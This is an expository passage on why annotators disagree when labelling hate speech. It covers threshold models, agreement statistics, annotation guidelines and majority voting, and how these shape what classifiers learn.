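Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models from psychology and educational testing, uses labels to estimate the severity of posts and the thresholds of annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They recruited 11,143 annotators in the United States, who answered ten questions about each comment that mentioned an identity group. One question asked whether the comment was hate speech, and the others covered features such as insult, dehumanisation and calls for violence. Each annotator saw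 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that hundreds of others also labelled. This overlap let them compare annotators who had otherwise seen different comments.

The model describes how likely an annotator is to choose answer k to a question instead of the next milder answer, k − 1:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people tend to answer yes. It is high for genocide and low for disrespect.
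- α describes the annotator. A higher value means that the annotator needs to see more hatefulness before giving the same answer.
- τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k from the answer below it.

With only two answers, τ drops out and the annotator's threshold is δ + α. A comment at the threshold has a 50% chance of a "yes", and a comment one unit above it has a 73% chance. In this model, unlike the simpler one, annotators can be inconsistent near their own thresholds.

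Kennedy and colleagues call α the annotator's "severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of a post. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) more clearly describes annotators with a high α as having a higher threshold for "hatefulness".

Putting the published estimates into the formula shows where agreement should be lowest. The hate speech question has a difficulty of 0.86, and Kennedy and colleagues give a hatefulness score for an example comment at each level of their scale. The last two columns below are calculations for annotators with an α of 0, not observed rates.

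| Level of the example comment | Hatefulness (θ) | Probability of "hate speech" | Probability that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | −2.99 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Hostility | 1.18 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Dehumanisation | 1.51 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Violence | 2.55 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Genocide | 2.69 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Expected agreement is lowest on the biased and hostile comments and higher at both ends. It is highest at the supportive end, because the supportive comment is almost four units below the threshold, while the genocidal one is less than two units above it. This may help explain why *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* found higher agreement on less hateful comments.

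Kennedy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 for the annotators' α values, so most of the measured differences between annotators were real rather than estimation error. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed annotators whose answers looked too random or too uniform, or whose α was extreme. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, these and other checks left 8,472 of the 11,143 annotators.

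Sachdeva and colleagues found poor agreement in the same corpus, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 on every question in its original form. The two results are compatible because Krippendorff's alpha treats annotators as interchangeable, whereas the Rasch model accounts for who gave each label. Kennedy and colleagues argue that each annotator needs to be consistent but that annotators don't need to agree with each other, and that two people with very different thresholds should disagree about a comment that falls between them. This is a good argument for a dataset that records who gave each label and corrects for it, but not for one that keeps only the majority label.

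The model also assumes that an annotator has the same α for every comment. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 4,276 annotators who had labelled both comments about Black people and comments about white people. For the typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when an equally hateful comment was about Black people. For the typical white annotator, the ratio was 0.97, or almost no difference. Individuals in both groups varied widely in both directions.

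Thresholds may also depend on what annotators think of the targeted group. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 Americans to rate eight social groups and then label posts mentioning them. For each extra point of competence they attributed to a group on an eight-point scale, people labelled about 3% more posts as hate speech. Treating each annotator as having a single threshold is still a useful approximation, but it will miss some disagreements about particular groups.

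### How much of the dip is arithmetic

If researchers collect yes-or-no labels and measure a post's severity by the share of annotators who label it "hateful", agreement is always lowest in the middle of the scale, because a share of one half means the annotators split evenly. Researchers would learn nothing about moderately hateful posts from this result, so they need to measure severity separately from those labels.

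Graded ratings have a milder version of the problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance of ratings with mean m is (m − 1)(5 − m), so the standard deviation can reach 2.0 at a mean of 3 but only 0.87 at a mean of 1.2. A mean near either end of the scale therefore guarantees some agreement. A mean in the middle allows disagreement but doesn't guarantee it, because everyone could choose 3, so the limit doesn't explain why people fail to agree on the midpoint.

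Agreement can be lowest in the middle of the scale even when annotators' perceptions vary by the same amount at every level of severity. Suppose their perceptions have a standard deviation of 1 point throughout, and they round to the nearest point on the scale, choosing the endpoint if their impression falls beyond it. Two annotators would then give the same rating 54% of the time to a post with a true severity of 1, but only 27% of the time to a post with a true severity of 3.

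This is the threshold model again, with a threshold between each pair of neighbouring ratings. The lowest and highest ratings each have only one neighbour, so there are fewer ways to disagree about them. The calculation shows that lower agreement in the middle of the scale is not by itself evidence that moderate posts are especially confusing. Researchers would need to find more disagreement in the middle than the ends of the scale can explain, preferably using one set of annotators to estimate severity and another to measure agreement.

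Average intensity ratings can also mislead when they include annotators who saw no hate. In *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024), five annotators labelled each tweet and rated hateful ones from 1 to 5, while a "normal" label counted as 0. Tweets that all five called hateful had an average intensity of 3.56, compared with 2.48 for all tweets that at least two called hateful. People may agree more about severe hate, but part of this gap arises because the zeros lower the average when annotators disagree. The lowest average in the wider group was 0.4, which is what two ratings of 1 and three zeros produce. Even if three annotators rate a tweet 4, its average is only 2.4 when the other two see no hate in it.

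A middling average can even come from ratings at opposite ends of the scale. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a tweet joking that Donald Trump would love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. On a scale where 0 is "not offensive", 1 is "maybe" and 2 is "offensive", three people gave it 0 and three gave it 2. Its average is exactly 1, although nobody chose 1. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an "Opposition Index" to pick out such cases:

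index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three terms are the shares of ratings at the low end, at the high end and in the middle. The index is 1 for the tweet about Trump but would be 0 if all six people had chosen "maybe". In the three datasets that Zhang and Çöltekin studied, relatively few posts had an index close to 1, so most middling averages probably don't come from ratings split entirely between the two ends. Many datasets have only about five ratings per post, so a single careless answer can change the index a good deal.

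### Split votes between hate, offensive and normal

Many datasets have a middle category instead of a severity scale. In the HateXplain corpus, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted words that justified their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the corpus's split votes before training classifiers on it. They found that annotators disagreed most about the offensive posts in the test set.

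| Label | Posts | Contested posts | Share contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 548 | 372 | 67.9% |
| Hate speech | 594 | 300 | 50.5% |
| Normal | 782 | 278 | 35.5% |

The counts add up to 1,924 posts, but Muhumuza and colleagues report a test set of 1,892. The difference is too small to change the pattern.

A middle category has two borders, which alone could make it the most contested. Suppose annotators on average place the border between normal and offensive at severity 4 and the border between offensive and hateful at 7. Each annotator's two borders shift up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A post of severity 5.5 is 1.5 points from both borders, and three annotators will split on it 67% of the time. A post of severity 2.5 is also 1.5 points from the nearest border, but the other border is 4.5 points away, so they will split only 40% of the time.

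Having fewer borders should then reduce disagreement, and some evidence supports this. When Sachdeva and colleagues merged the five answer options into two for each of the questions on dehumanisation, violence and inferior status, Krippendorff's alpha rose sharply for all three. They chose the mergers to make the Rasch model fit better, so this was not an independent test. The number of borders also can't fully explain low agreement, because Tonneau and colleagues used the same three labels in eight languages and obtained kappas from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

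Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the border between "hate speech" and "offensive". Of the 950 contested test posts, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes. If annotators had chosen labels at random in the proportions shown in the table, only about 18% of contested posts would have split this way, or 24% excluding posts that drew all three labels. The chi-square test reported alongside the 42.6% compares the three rates in the table and doesn't test whether disagreement is concentrated at this border. Most contested posts still had at least one "normal" vote, so annotators often disagreed about whether a post was objectionable at all.

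"Offensive" also probably doesn't always mean "moderately hateful". Obscene abuse of a man for his driving may be extremely offensive without attacking a group, and a polite proposal to bar a religious minority from public office may be hate speech. Annotators may be disagreeing about the kind of post as well as its severity. The disagreement figures for HateXplain match what the threshold model would predict if the three labels form a scale, but they don't show that the labels form one.

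### Whether disagreeing annotators highlighted the same words

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that annotators split between "hate" and "offensive" because they have different thresholds, not because they read carelessly. To test this, they compared the words highlighted by each pair of annotators, dividing the number highlighted by both by the number highlighted by at least one. The result is 1 for identical selections and 0 for no overlap.

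Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.770). If inattention had caused most of the disagreements, we would expect annotators who disagreed to have highlighted noticeably different words.

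The test makes random clicking less likely as the main cause, but it can't establish that thresholds cause the disagreement. Many posts contain one conspicuous slur, which even a hurried annotator would probably highlight. Two people could also highlight the same slur but understand it differently, one as an attack and the other as a joke between friends. Unclear rules would produce the same result if annotators had different ideas of what "offensive" covers.

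The test is also limited because it included only posts that every annotator had called hateful or offensive, which leaves out anyone who carelessly clicked "normal". Of the pairs with different labels, 26.9% had an overlap below 0.3, so a sizeable minority relied on largely different words. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that a 2–1 split on a post could still mean that one of its three annotators misread it.

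### Moderate, implicit and ambiguous posts

"Moderate", "implicit" and "ambiguous" describe different properties of a post, though people often treat them as the same because all such posts seem harder to label than an open threat. "Moderate" describes how severe the hate is. "Implicit" describes how the post expresses it, for example through code words or insinuation instead of slurs. An ambiguous post has more than one plausible meaning. A coded call for genocide is implicit but extreme, and it isn't ambiguous to a reader who knows the code.

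Implicit hate may not cause more disagreement than explicit hate. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate*, Botelho, Vidgen and Hale (2021) had pairs of experienced annotators label 5,000 tweets that combined text with an image. Overall agreement was low (kappa = 0.40), but the researchers were surprised to find that annotators agreed more often on implicit hate than on explicit hate.

Botelho and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their guidelines explained implicit hate at greater length because they expected it to be difficult, and annotators often couldn't tell whether an explicit slur was an attack or a reclaimed use by a member of the group it targets. The result comes from one dataset whose annotators each had at least four weeks of training, so untrained people might well find implicit hate harder.

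Annotators with identical thresholds can still disagree when a post is ambiguous. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a post that tells men not to call their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because some judged the author's purpose and others the quoted words. Its average rating is close to the middle, but the post is hard to read as moderately offensive, since it either condemns an insult or repeats one.

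Graded ratings can in principle separate a moderately hateful post from one with two opposite meanings. Ratings of the first should cluster around the middle, while ratings of the second should gather at both ends. But this takes many annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin warn that the usual statistics for detecting two clusters are unstable with around five ratings per post. Yes-or-no labels cannot separate the two kinds of post, since either kind can get three "hateful" votes and two "not hateful" votes.

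### Why posts labelled hateful are more contested

Muhumuza and colleagues found that annotators of the HateXplain dataset split on 50.5% of the posts labelled as hate speech but on only 35.5% of those labelled normal. This suggests that agreement depends on more than a post's distance from the threshold.

The threshold model can explain such a difference without assuming that hateful posts are harder to judge. Many harmless posts are far below every annotator's threshold, while many posts labeled hateful are only just above the threshold. Suppose a dataset has 900 posts of severity 1, 60 of severity 4, 30 of severity 6 and 10 of severity 9, and three annotators label each post with the thresholds used earlier. About 45 posts will receive a majority label of "hateful", and 48% of those will be contested, compared with 4% of the other posts. The gap depends on the mix of posts, so a dataset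 of mostly extreme hate could show the opposite pattern.

How researchers count agreement can exaggerate the gap. Botelho and colleagues report that annotators initially agreed on 68.8% of tweets with no hate but only 29% of hateful ones. But for hateful tweets, annotators also had to agree on whether the hate was in the text, the image or both, and whether it was implicit or explicit. Weighted by the number of tweets in each category, the reported rates give 49% agreement overall, which is consistent with the report that annotators disagreed about at least one of these labels on 51% of tweets. The 29% therefore seems to count only hateful tweets on which annotators agreed about every label, and they probably agreed more often that those tweets were hateful.

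## What annotation guidelines change

Guidelines can bring annotators' thresholds for hate speech closer together, which raises agreement. They can also move the average threshold, changing which posts get labeled hateful and therefore what a classifier learns to flag. A change in guidelines often does both, so a rise in agreement may come with a different definition of hate speech.

### Opinions and rulings

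In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view of a post, while in prescriptive annotation they apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) proposed this distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and argued that researchers should choose one approach based on the dataset's purpose. A sociologist studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive annotation for content moderation.

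The choice between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines also determines what low agreement means. In a descriptive dataset it may just reflect divided opinion, while every disagreement in a prescriptive dataset is a fault that researchers can address by retraining the annotator or rewriting the rule.

Some datasets are neither clearly prescriptive nor clearly descriptive. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly place two of them in either category. The guidelines for one of these listed 11 criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators had to decide for themselves what was problematic. A classifier trained on such labels learns a mixture of the written rule and the annotators' opinions, in unknown proportions.

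### Three groups and the same 200 tweets

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets from a corpus Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. They chose only tweets on which the three original annotators had split two to one. Half had a majority label of "hateful". Sixty crowdworkers in the UK, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, then labelled all 200 tweets as hateful or not.

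The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. They had a link to detailed guidelines and instructions to disregard their own feelings. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

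| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement (p < 0.001), while the short definition had no noticeable effect. The control group, which had only the short definition, disagreed about much the same tweets as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members fell back on their own opinions.

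Label frequency affects kappa but doesn't explain the higher kappa under the detailed guidelines. If the percentages refer to pairs of annotators, the rarer label made up about 17% of the labels under the detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two groups. That difference should have lowered kappa slightly.

A kappa of 0.78 is very high for contested tweets, but these tweets may not have been very divisive. Three votes are a weak measure of disagreement, and one careless click could have split the vote on some of them. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines and doesn't show which part of it mattered. If many of the tweets raised the same question, such as whether a slur used in passing counts as hate speech, a single rule could have settled most of them. The 20 annotators may also have shared a misreading of the guidelines.

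### Why a short definition doesn't help much

The German refugee-crisis study had a similar result. Ross and colleagues surveyed 56 people, showing 25 of them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet, and the other 31 no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, then rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6. The definition did not consistently raise agreement, and alpha stayed below 0.30 with or without it. Even the researchers, who knew the definitions in the literature, had reached an alpha of only 0.38.

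The definition did change some answers. People who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't (p = 0.01). They also gave the same answer to the hate-speech and ban questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that participants partly aligned their opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's text listed things users may not do, so anyone who thought a tweet fitted the definition had already concluded that it broke the rules.

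The definition made little difference to how people answered the hate-speech question. The two groups called 33% and 40% of the tweets hate speech, not a significant difference, and the share of people who chose "hate speech" for each tweet correlated at 0.90 between the groups. Twenty tweets may be too few to detect a modest benefit, but the result is consistent with that of the control group in the later experiment.

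The definition left so much open that two people could accept all of it and still give opposite answers. Twitter's rules barred users from promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on grounds such as race, national origin and religion. Someone who applies this to "the refugees will live off our money" must decide whether refugees are a protected group, since the list didn't mention refugee or immigration status, and whether a prediction about welfare is an attack.

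Detailed rules answer annotators' questions in advance, and training reveals where annotators have misread the rules, but neither removes disagreement entirely. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, point out that even courts have difficulty applying hate-speech law consistently. They argue that a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline posts if it states where the border is.

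### Guidelines for one borderline post

The post about refugees and "our money" is a useful test of the main tools for writing guidelines.

Under the scheme in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, annotators decide whether a comment's attitude is positive, negative or neutral, then whether it targets an individual or a group, and then how it expresses the attitude, for example through an insult, a generalisation, a suggestion or a threat. They don't decide whether the comment is hate speech. The researchers do that afterwards by choosing which combinations of labels count. Most people would probably label the refugee post a negative generalisation about a group, so it doesn't count if the researchers require a suggestion or a threat. They can later include generalisations without having the posts relabelled.

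Khurana and colleagues list five things a definition of hate speech should specify: which groups it covers, whether it protects dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequences the post might have. They do not count "They should lock you up!" as hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority, because nothing links the threat to the group. Under their definition, adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech.

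A rule such as "generalisations count if they degrade the group" needs borderline examples of what does and doesn't count. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) discusses a post that objects to giving a loan to someone "who can be deported at will". An earlier dataset had labelled it hateful. Under the paper's legal definitions, it is discriminatory but not hate speech, because it doesn't directly insult, dehumanise or humiliate immigrants. Comparing a group to insects would count as hate speech. By analogy, the refugee post falls just outside the definition, but it would fall inside if it called refugees parasites.

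**Pilot rounds.** Annotators label a small batch independently, compare their answers and discuss the differences. If half of them count refugees as a national group and half don't, the guidelines need a sentence about refugees. The next round should use new posts, because people who have just discussed a post will agree about it even if they would still disagree about similar ones. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that annotators should record which guideline they applied to each post, since most projects lose this information. Two annotators might both label a post about refugees "not hate speech", one because refugees aren't on the list of protected groups and the other because the post isn't an attack. They could then disagree about a post that clearly attacks refugees.

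Luo and colleagues let annotators choose "unclear" when they would need more context to label a post, and 28 of the first 488 posts (5.7%) ended up with that label. The option could suit the refugee post, because whoever wrote it might be mocking people who say such things, and the words alone may not show whether that is so. An "unclear" option prevents some forced guesses, but annotators can also use it to avoid hard decisions. It probably works best if the guidelines reserve it for missing information. Researchers also have to decide what a classifier should learn from these posts.

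**Rating and best-worst scales.** A rating scale lets annotators call the post mildly hateful instead of choosing yes or no. But one person's 3 may be another's 4, and in the German study the six-point scale also had an alpha below 0.30. With best-worst scaling, a strict annotator and a lenient one can give identical answers, because they only compare posts. They see four posts and pick the most and the least hateful, which settles five of the six possible pairs. A post's score is the share of its appearances in which it was picked as most hateful, minus the share in which it was picked as least hateful. These scores only rank the posts, so someone still has to decide how high a post must rank to count as hate speech.

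### Agreement under more detailed schemes

The table gives agreement for a layered scheme, a legal one, and one that matches posts to individual platform rules.

| Source | What annotators decided | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annotating for Hate Speech* | Hate speech or not, under Maltese criminal law | 76.8% | Kappa 0.48 or 0.54 |
| *Annotating for Hate Speech* | Layered questions, converted to yes or no | 84.6% | Kappa 0.58 or 0.69 |
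| Luo and colleagues | Violates a legal or platform definition, does not, or unclear | Not given | Alpha 0.623 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether a hateful example matches a given Facebook rule | 89.6% | Alpha 0.521 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Whether a non-hateful example is relevant to a given rule | 91.2% | Alpha 0.809 |

The first two rows come from a pilot with 24 people and 15 comments, in which half the people used each scheme. *Annotating for Hate Speech* reports that Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69 and Randolph's kappa from 0.48 to 0.58. The paper seems to have swapped the two coefficients. With two labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one half, so raw agreement of 76.8% must give 0.54 and 84.6% must give 0.69. Fleiss's kappa can't be higher than Randolph's here, so it probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

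That is still an improvement, but some of it may come from converting the answers to yes or no. Annotators disagreed most about how a comment expressed its attitude. If one saw sarcasm and another saw an insult, the conversion would treat their answers as the same, because neither is a suggestion or a threat.

For the legal scheme, Luo and colleagues used 11 definitions: two sections of Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the policies of five social media platforms. Ten law students labelled the posts, with at least three students per post. Their agreement, an alpha of 0.623, is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67 but fairly good given that only 4.5% of the posts violated a definition.

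In *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), students looked for examples that matched each of the 41 hate-speech rules Facebook published in 2022, and other annotators checked the matches. This is easier than ordinary annotation, in which people have to work out which of the 41 rules a post might break.

The two alphas differ widely, although raw agreement was almost the same. The figures imply that the rarer answer made up about 12% of judgements on hateful examples and about 36% on the others, which would explain most of the gap. Zheng and colleagues also discarded any example that even one annotator rejected. The remaining examples are suitable for testing whether a classifier recognises clear violations, but this procedure will have removed many borderline ones.

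### A pilot alpha of 0.7 and a final kappa of 0.50

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a strict pilot for HateDay, a dataset of 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The three annotators for each language or country practised on batches of 100 posts from older hate-speech datasets until they reached an alpha of 0.7. The 2026 study of 540,000 tweets by Tonneau and colleagues reports a kappa of only 0.50.

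The two results are not independent. Both studies sampled the same day's tweets in the same languages and countries, and both describe a team of 36 annotators. The 2026 study, which points readers to the HateDay dataset for its annotations, appears to be a larger version of the same project, with 45,000 tweets per language or country.

The alphas of 0.7 in the pilot and 0.50 in the main task come from different material. The pilot posts were drawn from hate-speech datasets, where hateful posts are common, while almost all of the ordinary tweets were neutral. In HateDay, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, so any two annotators agreed about 95.5% of the time on average. If the three labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.7 would require only 80% raw agreement. Raw agreement may therefore have been higher in the main task even though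 alpha was lower.

There may be other causes too. An alpha based on 100 posts has a wide margin of error, so annotators who repeat the pilot until they pass may pass partly by luck. They may also tire or drift from the guidelines over 20,000 tweets. Repeating a pilot batch halfway through would have helped separate these explanations from the effect of rare labels.

The kappa of 0.50 also describes the original labels in the 2026 study, not the final ones. Annotators discussed tweets that had no majority label, and the first author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful. The final labels are probably more consistent than the original ones, but part of that consistency comes from one person's judgement. The first author's check could not find hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed. The researchers also hid known hateful tweets in each batch of 2,500 tweets and sent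 the whole batch back if an annotator missed any. This could catch annotators who overlooked hateful tweets, but not those who flagged too many.

The definition of hate speech also seems to have changed between the studies. HateDay included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these made up 66% of the hateful German tweets. The 2026 study followed Twitter's policy, which didn't protect political groups. HateDay labelled 1.0% of German tweets hateful, while the later study labelled about 0.5% (214 of 45,000). Different sampling and the extra review may explain some of the fall, but leaving out political hate would be enough to cause a drop at least this large.

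### How guidelines reach a classifier's predictions

Luo and colleagues had the law students relabel 70 posts from four older datasets, and the results show how much the labels can change on the same posts.

| Older dataset | Posts | Hateful under the old labels | Violations under the legal definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (offensive posts about social groups) | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
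| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext (Reddit comments) | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Overall, the number of positive posts fell from 33 to 12. A classifier trained on the old labels would learn to flag insinuations and everyday prejudice, while one trained on the new labels would learn to ignore most of them. The number rose slightly for HateXplain, so the legal definitions didn't simply raise everyone's threshold. The samples are small, but the change from 16 to 0 in the last two rows is too large to dismiss. It also shows why merging datasets is risky. As *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) notes, the same label can have different meanings in different datasets, so a classifier trained on several may receive contradictory examples.

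HateDay offers some evidence that a classifier does better when its training data and the test define hate speech in similar ways. On Nigerian tweets, the best open-source classifier had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. (Average precision summarises precision across all cut-offs for flagging a post.) Perspective did better on tweets from the United States and India. The researchers suggest that the open-source classifier did well on Nigerian tweets because its training data and HateDay used partly the same definition and instructions. It may also have benefited from training on Nigerian English. The comparison rests on roughly 60 hateful tweets, about 0.3% of the 20,000 labelled.

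A direct test would train classifiers on the same posts labelled under different guidelines. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test, but they kept the definitions the same and changed only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts and collected three sets of labels per layout for the same 3,000 tweets. In one layout, the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared together on one screen. In two others, they appeared on separate screens for each tweet, in either order. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through them again to answer the other.

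In a study by Kern and colleagues, people labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when the hate-speech question shared a screen with a second question, but 33.5% when they answered the hate-speech question for all their tweets first. The researchers then trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model from 2018. For hate speech, agreement between classifiers trained on different layouts had an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they did not always flag the same tweets even though the definition of hate speech had not changed.

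It is less clear how much of that difference came from the layouts. Two classifiers trained on separate sets of labels from the same layout would also disagree sometimes, and the study didn't measure how often. Classifiers also scored no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which would be surprising if each had learned a different idea of hate speech. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that layout changes labels than that it changes what classifiers learn. A stronger test would collect two independent sets of labels under each of two sets of guidelines and train a classifier on each set of labels. Differences between classifiers trained under the same guidelines would show how much predictions vary when the guidelines don't change.

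Adding training data written for particular rules can change a classifier. When Zheng and colleagues added their examples to the training data of a popular open-source classifier, it followed Facebook's rules significantly better and also improved on HateCheck, a separate collection of test cases. Its score on its original test data stayed about the same, which shows why an ordinary test score is a poor check on whether a classifier follows a policy. The posts were new as well as the labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of guidelines. *DefVerify* (2024) proposes a procedure for checking whether a classifier's behaviour matches the definition behind its dataset. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), giving models a dataset's definition, without training them on it, changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of their predictions.

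### Whether higher agreement produces a better classifier

The usual argument for detailed guidelines is that disagreement means some labels are wrong, and wrong labels train a classifier to make mistakes, so higher agreement leads to a better classifier. This holds if the rule is right and stays the same. If a platform has settled on a policy and its annotators keep misreading one sentence, rewriting that sentence should improve both agreement and the classifier.

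Errors that annotators make independently usually do less damage than errors they share. If people sometimes mislabel posts at random, a classifier can still learn the general pattern from thousands of other examples. When Kern and colleagues took the most common hate-speech label for each tweet, agreement between layouts was 0.48 to 0.60. For the classifiers' predictions, it was 0.75 to 0.84, so training seems to have averaged out some of the noise. But training can't average out a mistake in the guidelines, because every annotator who follows them will make it.

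Agreement can also rise because the rule has become narrower. Suppose a sample contains 100 posts that cause the harm a platform wants to prevent. A narrow rule covers only 40 of them, and annotators apply it perfectly. A classifier that learns this rule perfectly will have an F1 of 1.00 on test labels made under that rule, but it will find only 40 of the 100 harmful posts, so its F1 for detecting the harm is 0.57. Under a broader rule, annotators disagree more and the classifier makes mistakes. If it finds 75 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 25 others, its F1 for detecting the harm is 0.75. The second classifier is more useful, although it was trained on less reliable labels.

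Whether a rule is too narrow depends on its purpose. The legal definitions excluded all 20 posts taken from the Implicit Hate Speech dataset. That may be right for a regulator that can fine people, but it would be a serious failure for a forum trying to protect its members from constant insinuation. Agreement among law students doesn't show which harms a classifier should look for.

This is not a reason to prefer vague guidelines, because a classifier trained on unguided opinions also enforces a standard, but an unwritten one. Röttger and colleagues argue that explicit guidelines let people examine and challenge the belief that a dataset encodes. If a list of protected groups leaves out refugees, for example, critics can point this out and ask for a change. They can do so only if the researchers or the platform publish the guidelines along with the agreement score.

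## Majority voting and what it does to a trained classifier

Even with good guidelines, annotators disagree about some posts, but classifiers are usually trained on one label per post. Most researchers use the majority label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how researchers build hate-speech datasets, counts 48 datasets whose creators settled disagreements this way. Voting is good at removing careless mistakes but works less well on borderline posts, where the result can depend on which annotators happened to label the post.

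### The case for majority voting

Suppose every post has one correct label, and each annotator finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three reaches the correct label if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Voting has cut the error rate from 20% to about 10% without anyone needing to know which annotators are more accurate. A panel of five would cut it to about 6%.

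*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) found that, on data with many labels per item, majority voting did better than most statistical models for inferring true labels. Many hate-speech datasets have only three to five labels per post, so the result may not apply to them.

The calculation assumes that each post has a correct label, that annotators are usually right, and that their errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful for borderline posts.

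Even when annotators average 80% accuracy, most of them may misjudge certain posts, such as hate in polite or coded language. Adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate on these posts. If each annotator has a 40% chance of recognising a post as hateful, a majority vote is correct 35% of the time with three annotators and 32% with five.

Annotators' errors may also not be independent. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) defends the independence assumption on the grounds that crowdworkers generally don't know each other and can't see each other's answers. That rules out copying, but annotators can still make the same mistake separately. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter) mentions a project on marking names in text in which annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. Suppose every annotator mislabels the 10% of posts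 that contain an unfamiliar code word, and each is right about 89% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three is now right 87% of the time, and adding more annotators can't raise that above 90%.

### How often a second panel reverses the label

If a policy doesn't settle which label is correct, the majority label can still estimate what most people would say. How well it does so depends on the share of possible annotators who would call the post hateful. At 75%, a random panel of three labels the post "hateful" 84% of the time. A second panel reaches the opposite result from the first with probability

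2 × 0.84 × 0.16 ≈ 0.26

The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for panels of five.

| Annotators who would say "hateful" | Panels of three that label it "hateful" | Second panel of three reverses the first | Second panel of five reverses the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 5% | 2% |
| 75% | 84% | 26% | 19% |
| 60% | 65% | 46% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the threshold model, the 75% row corresponds to a post only one point above the average threshold. Larger panels help find the majority opinion on such a post, but not on one that divides people evenly, because it has no majority opinion.

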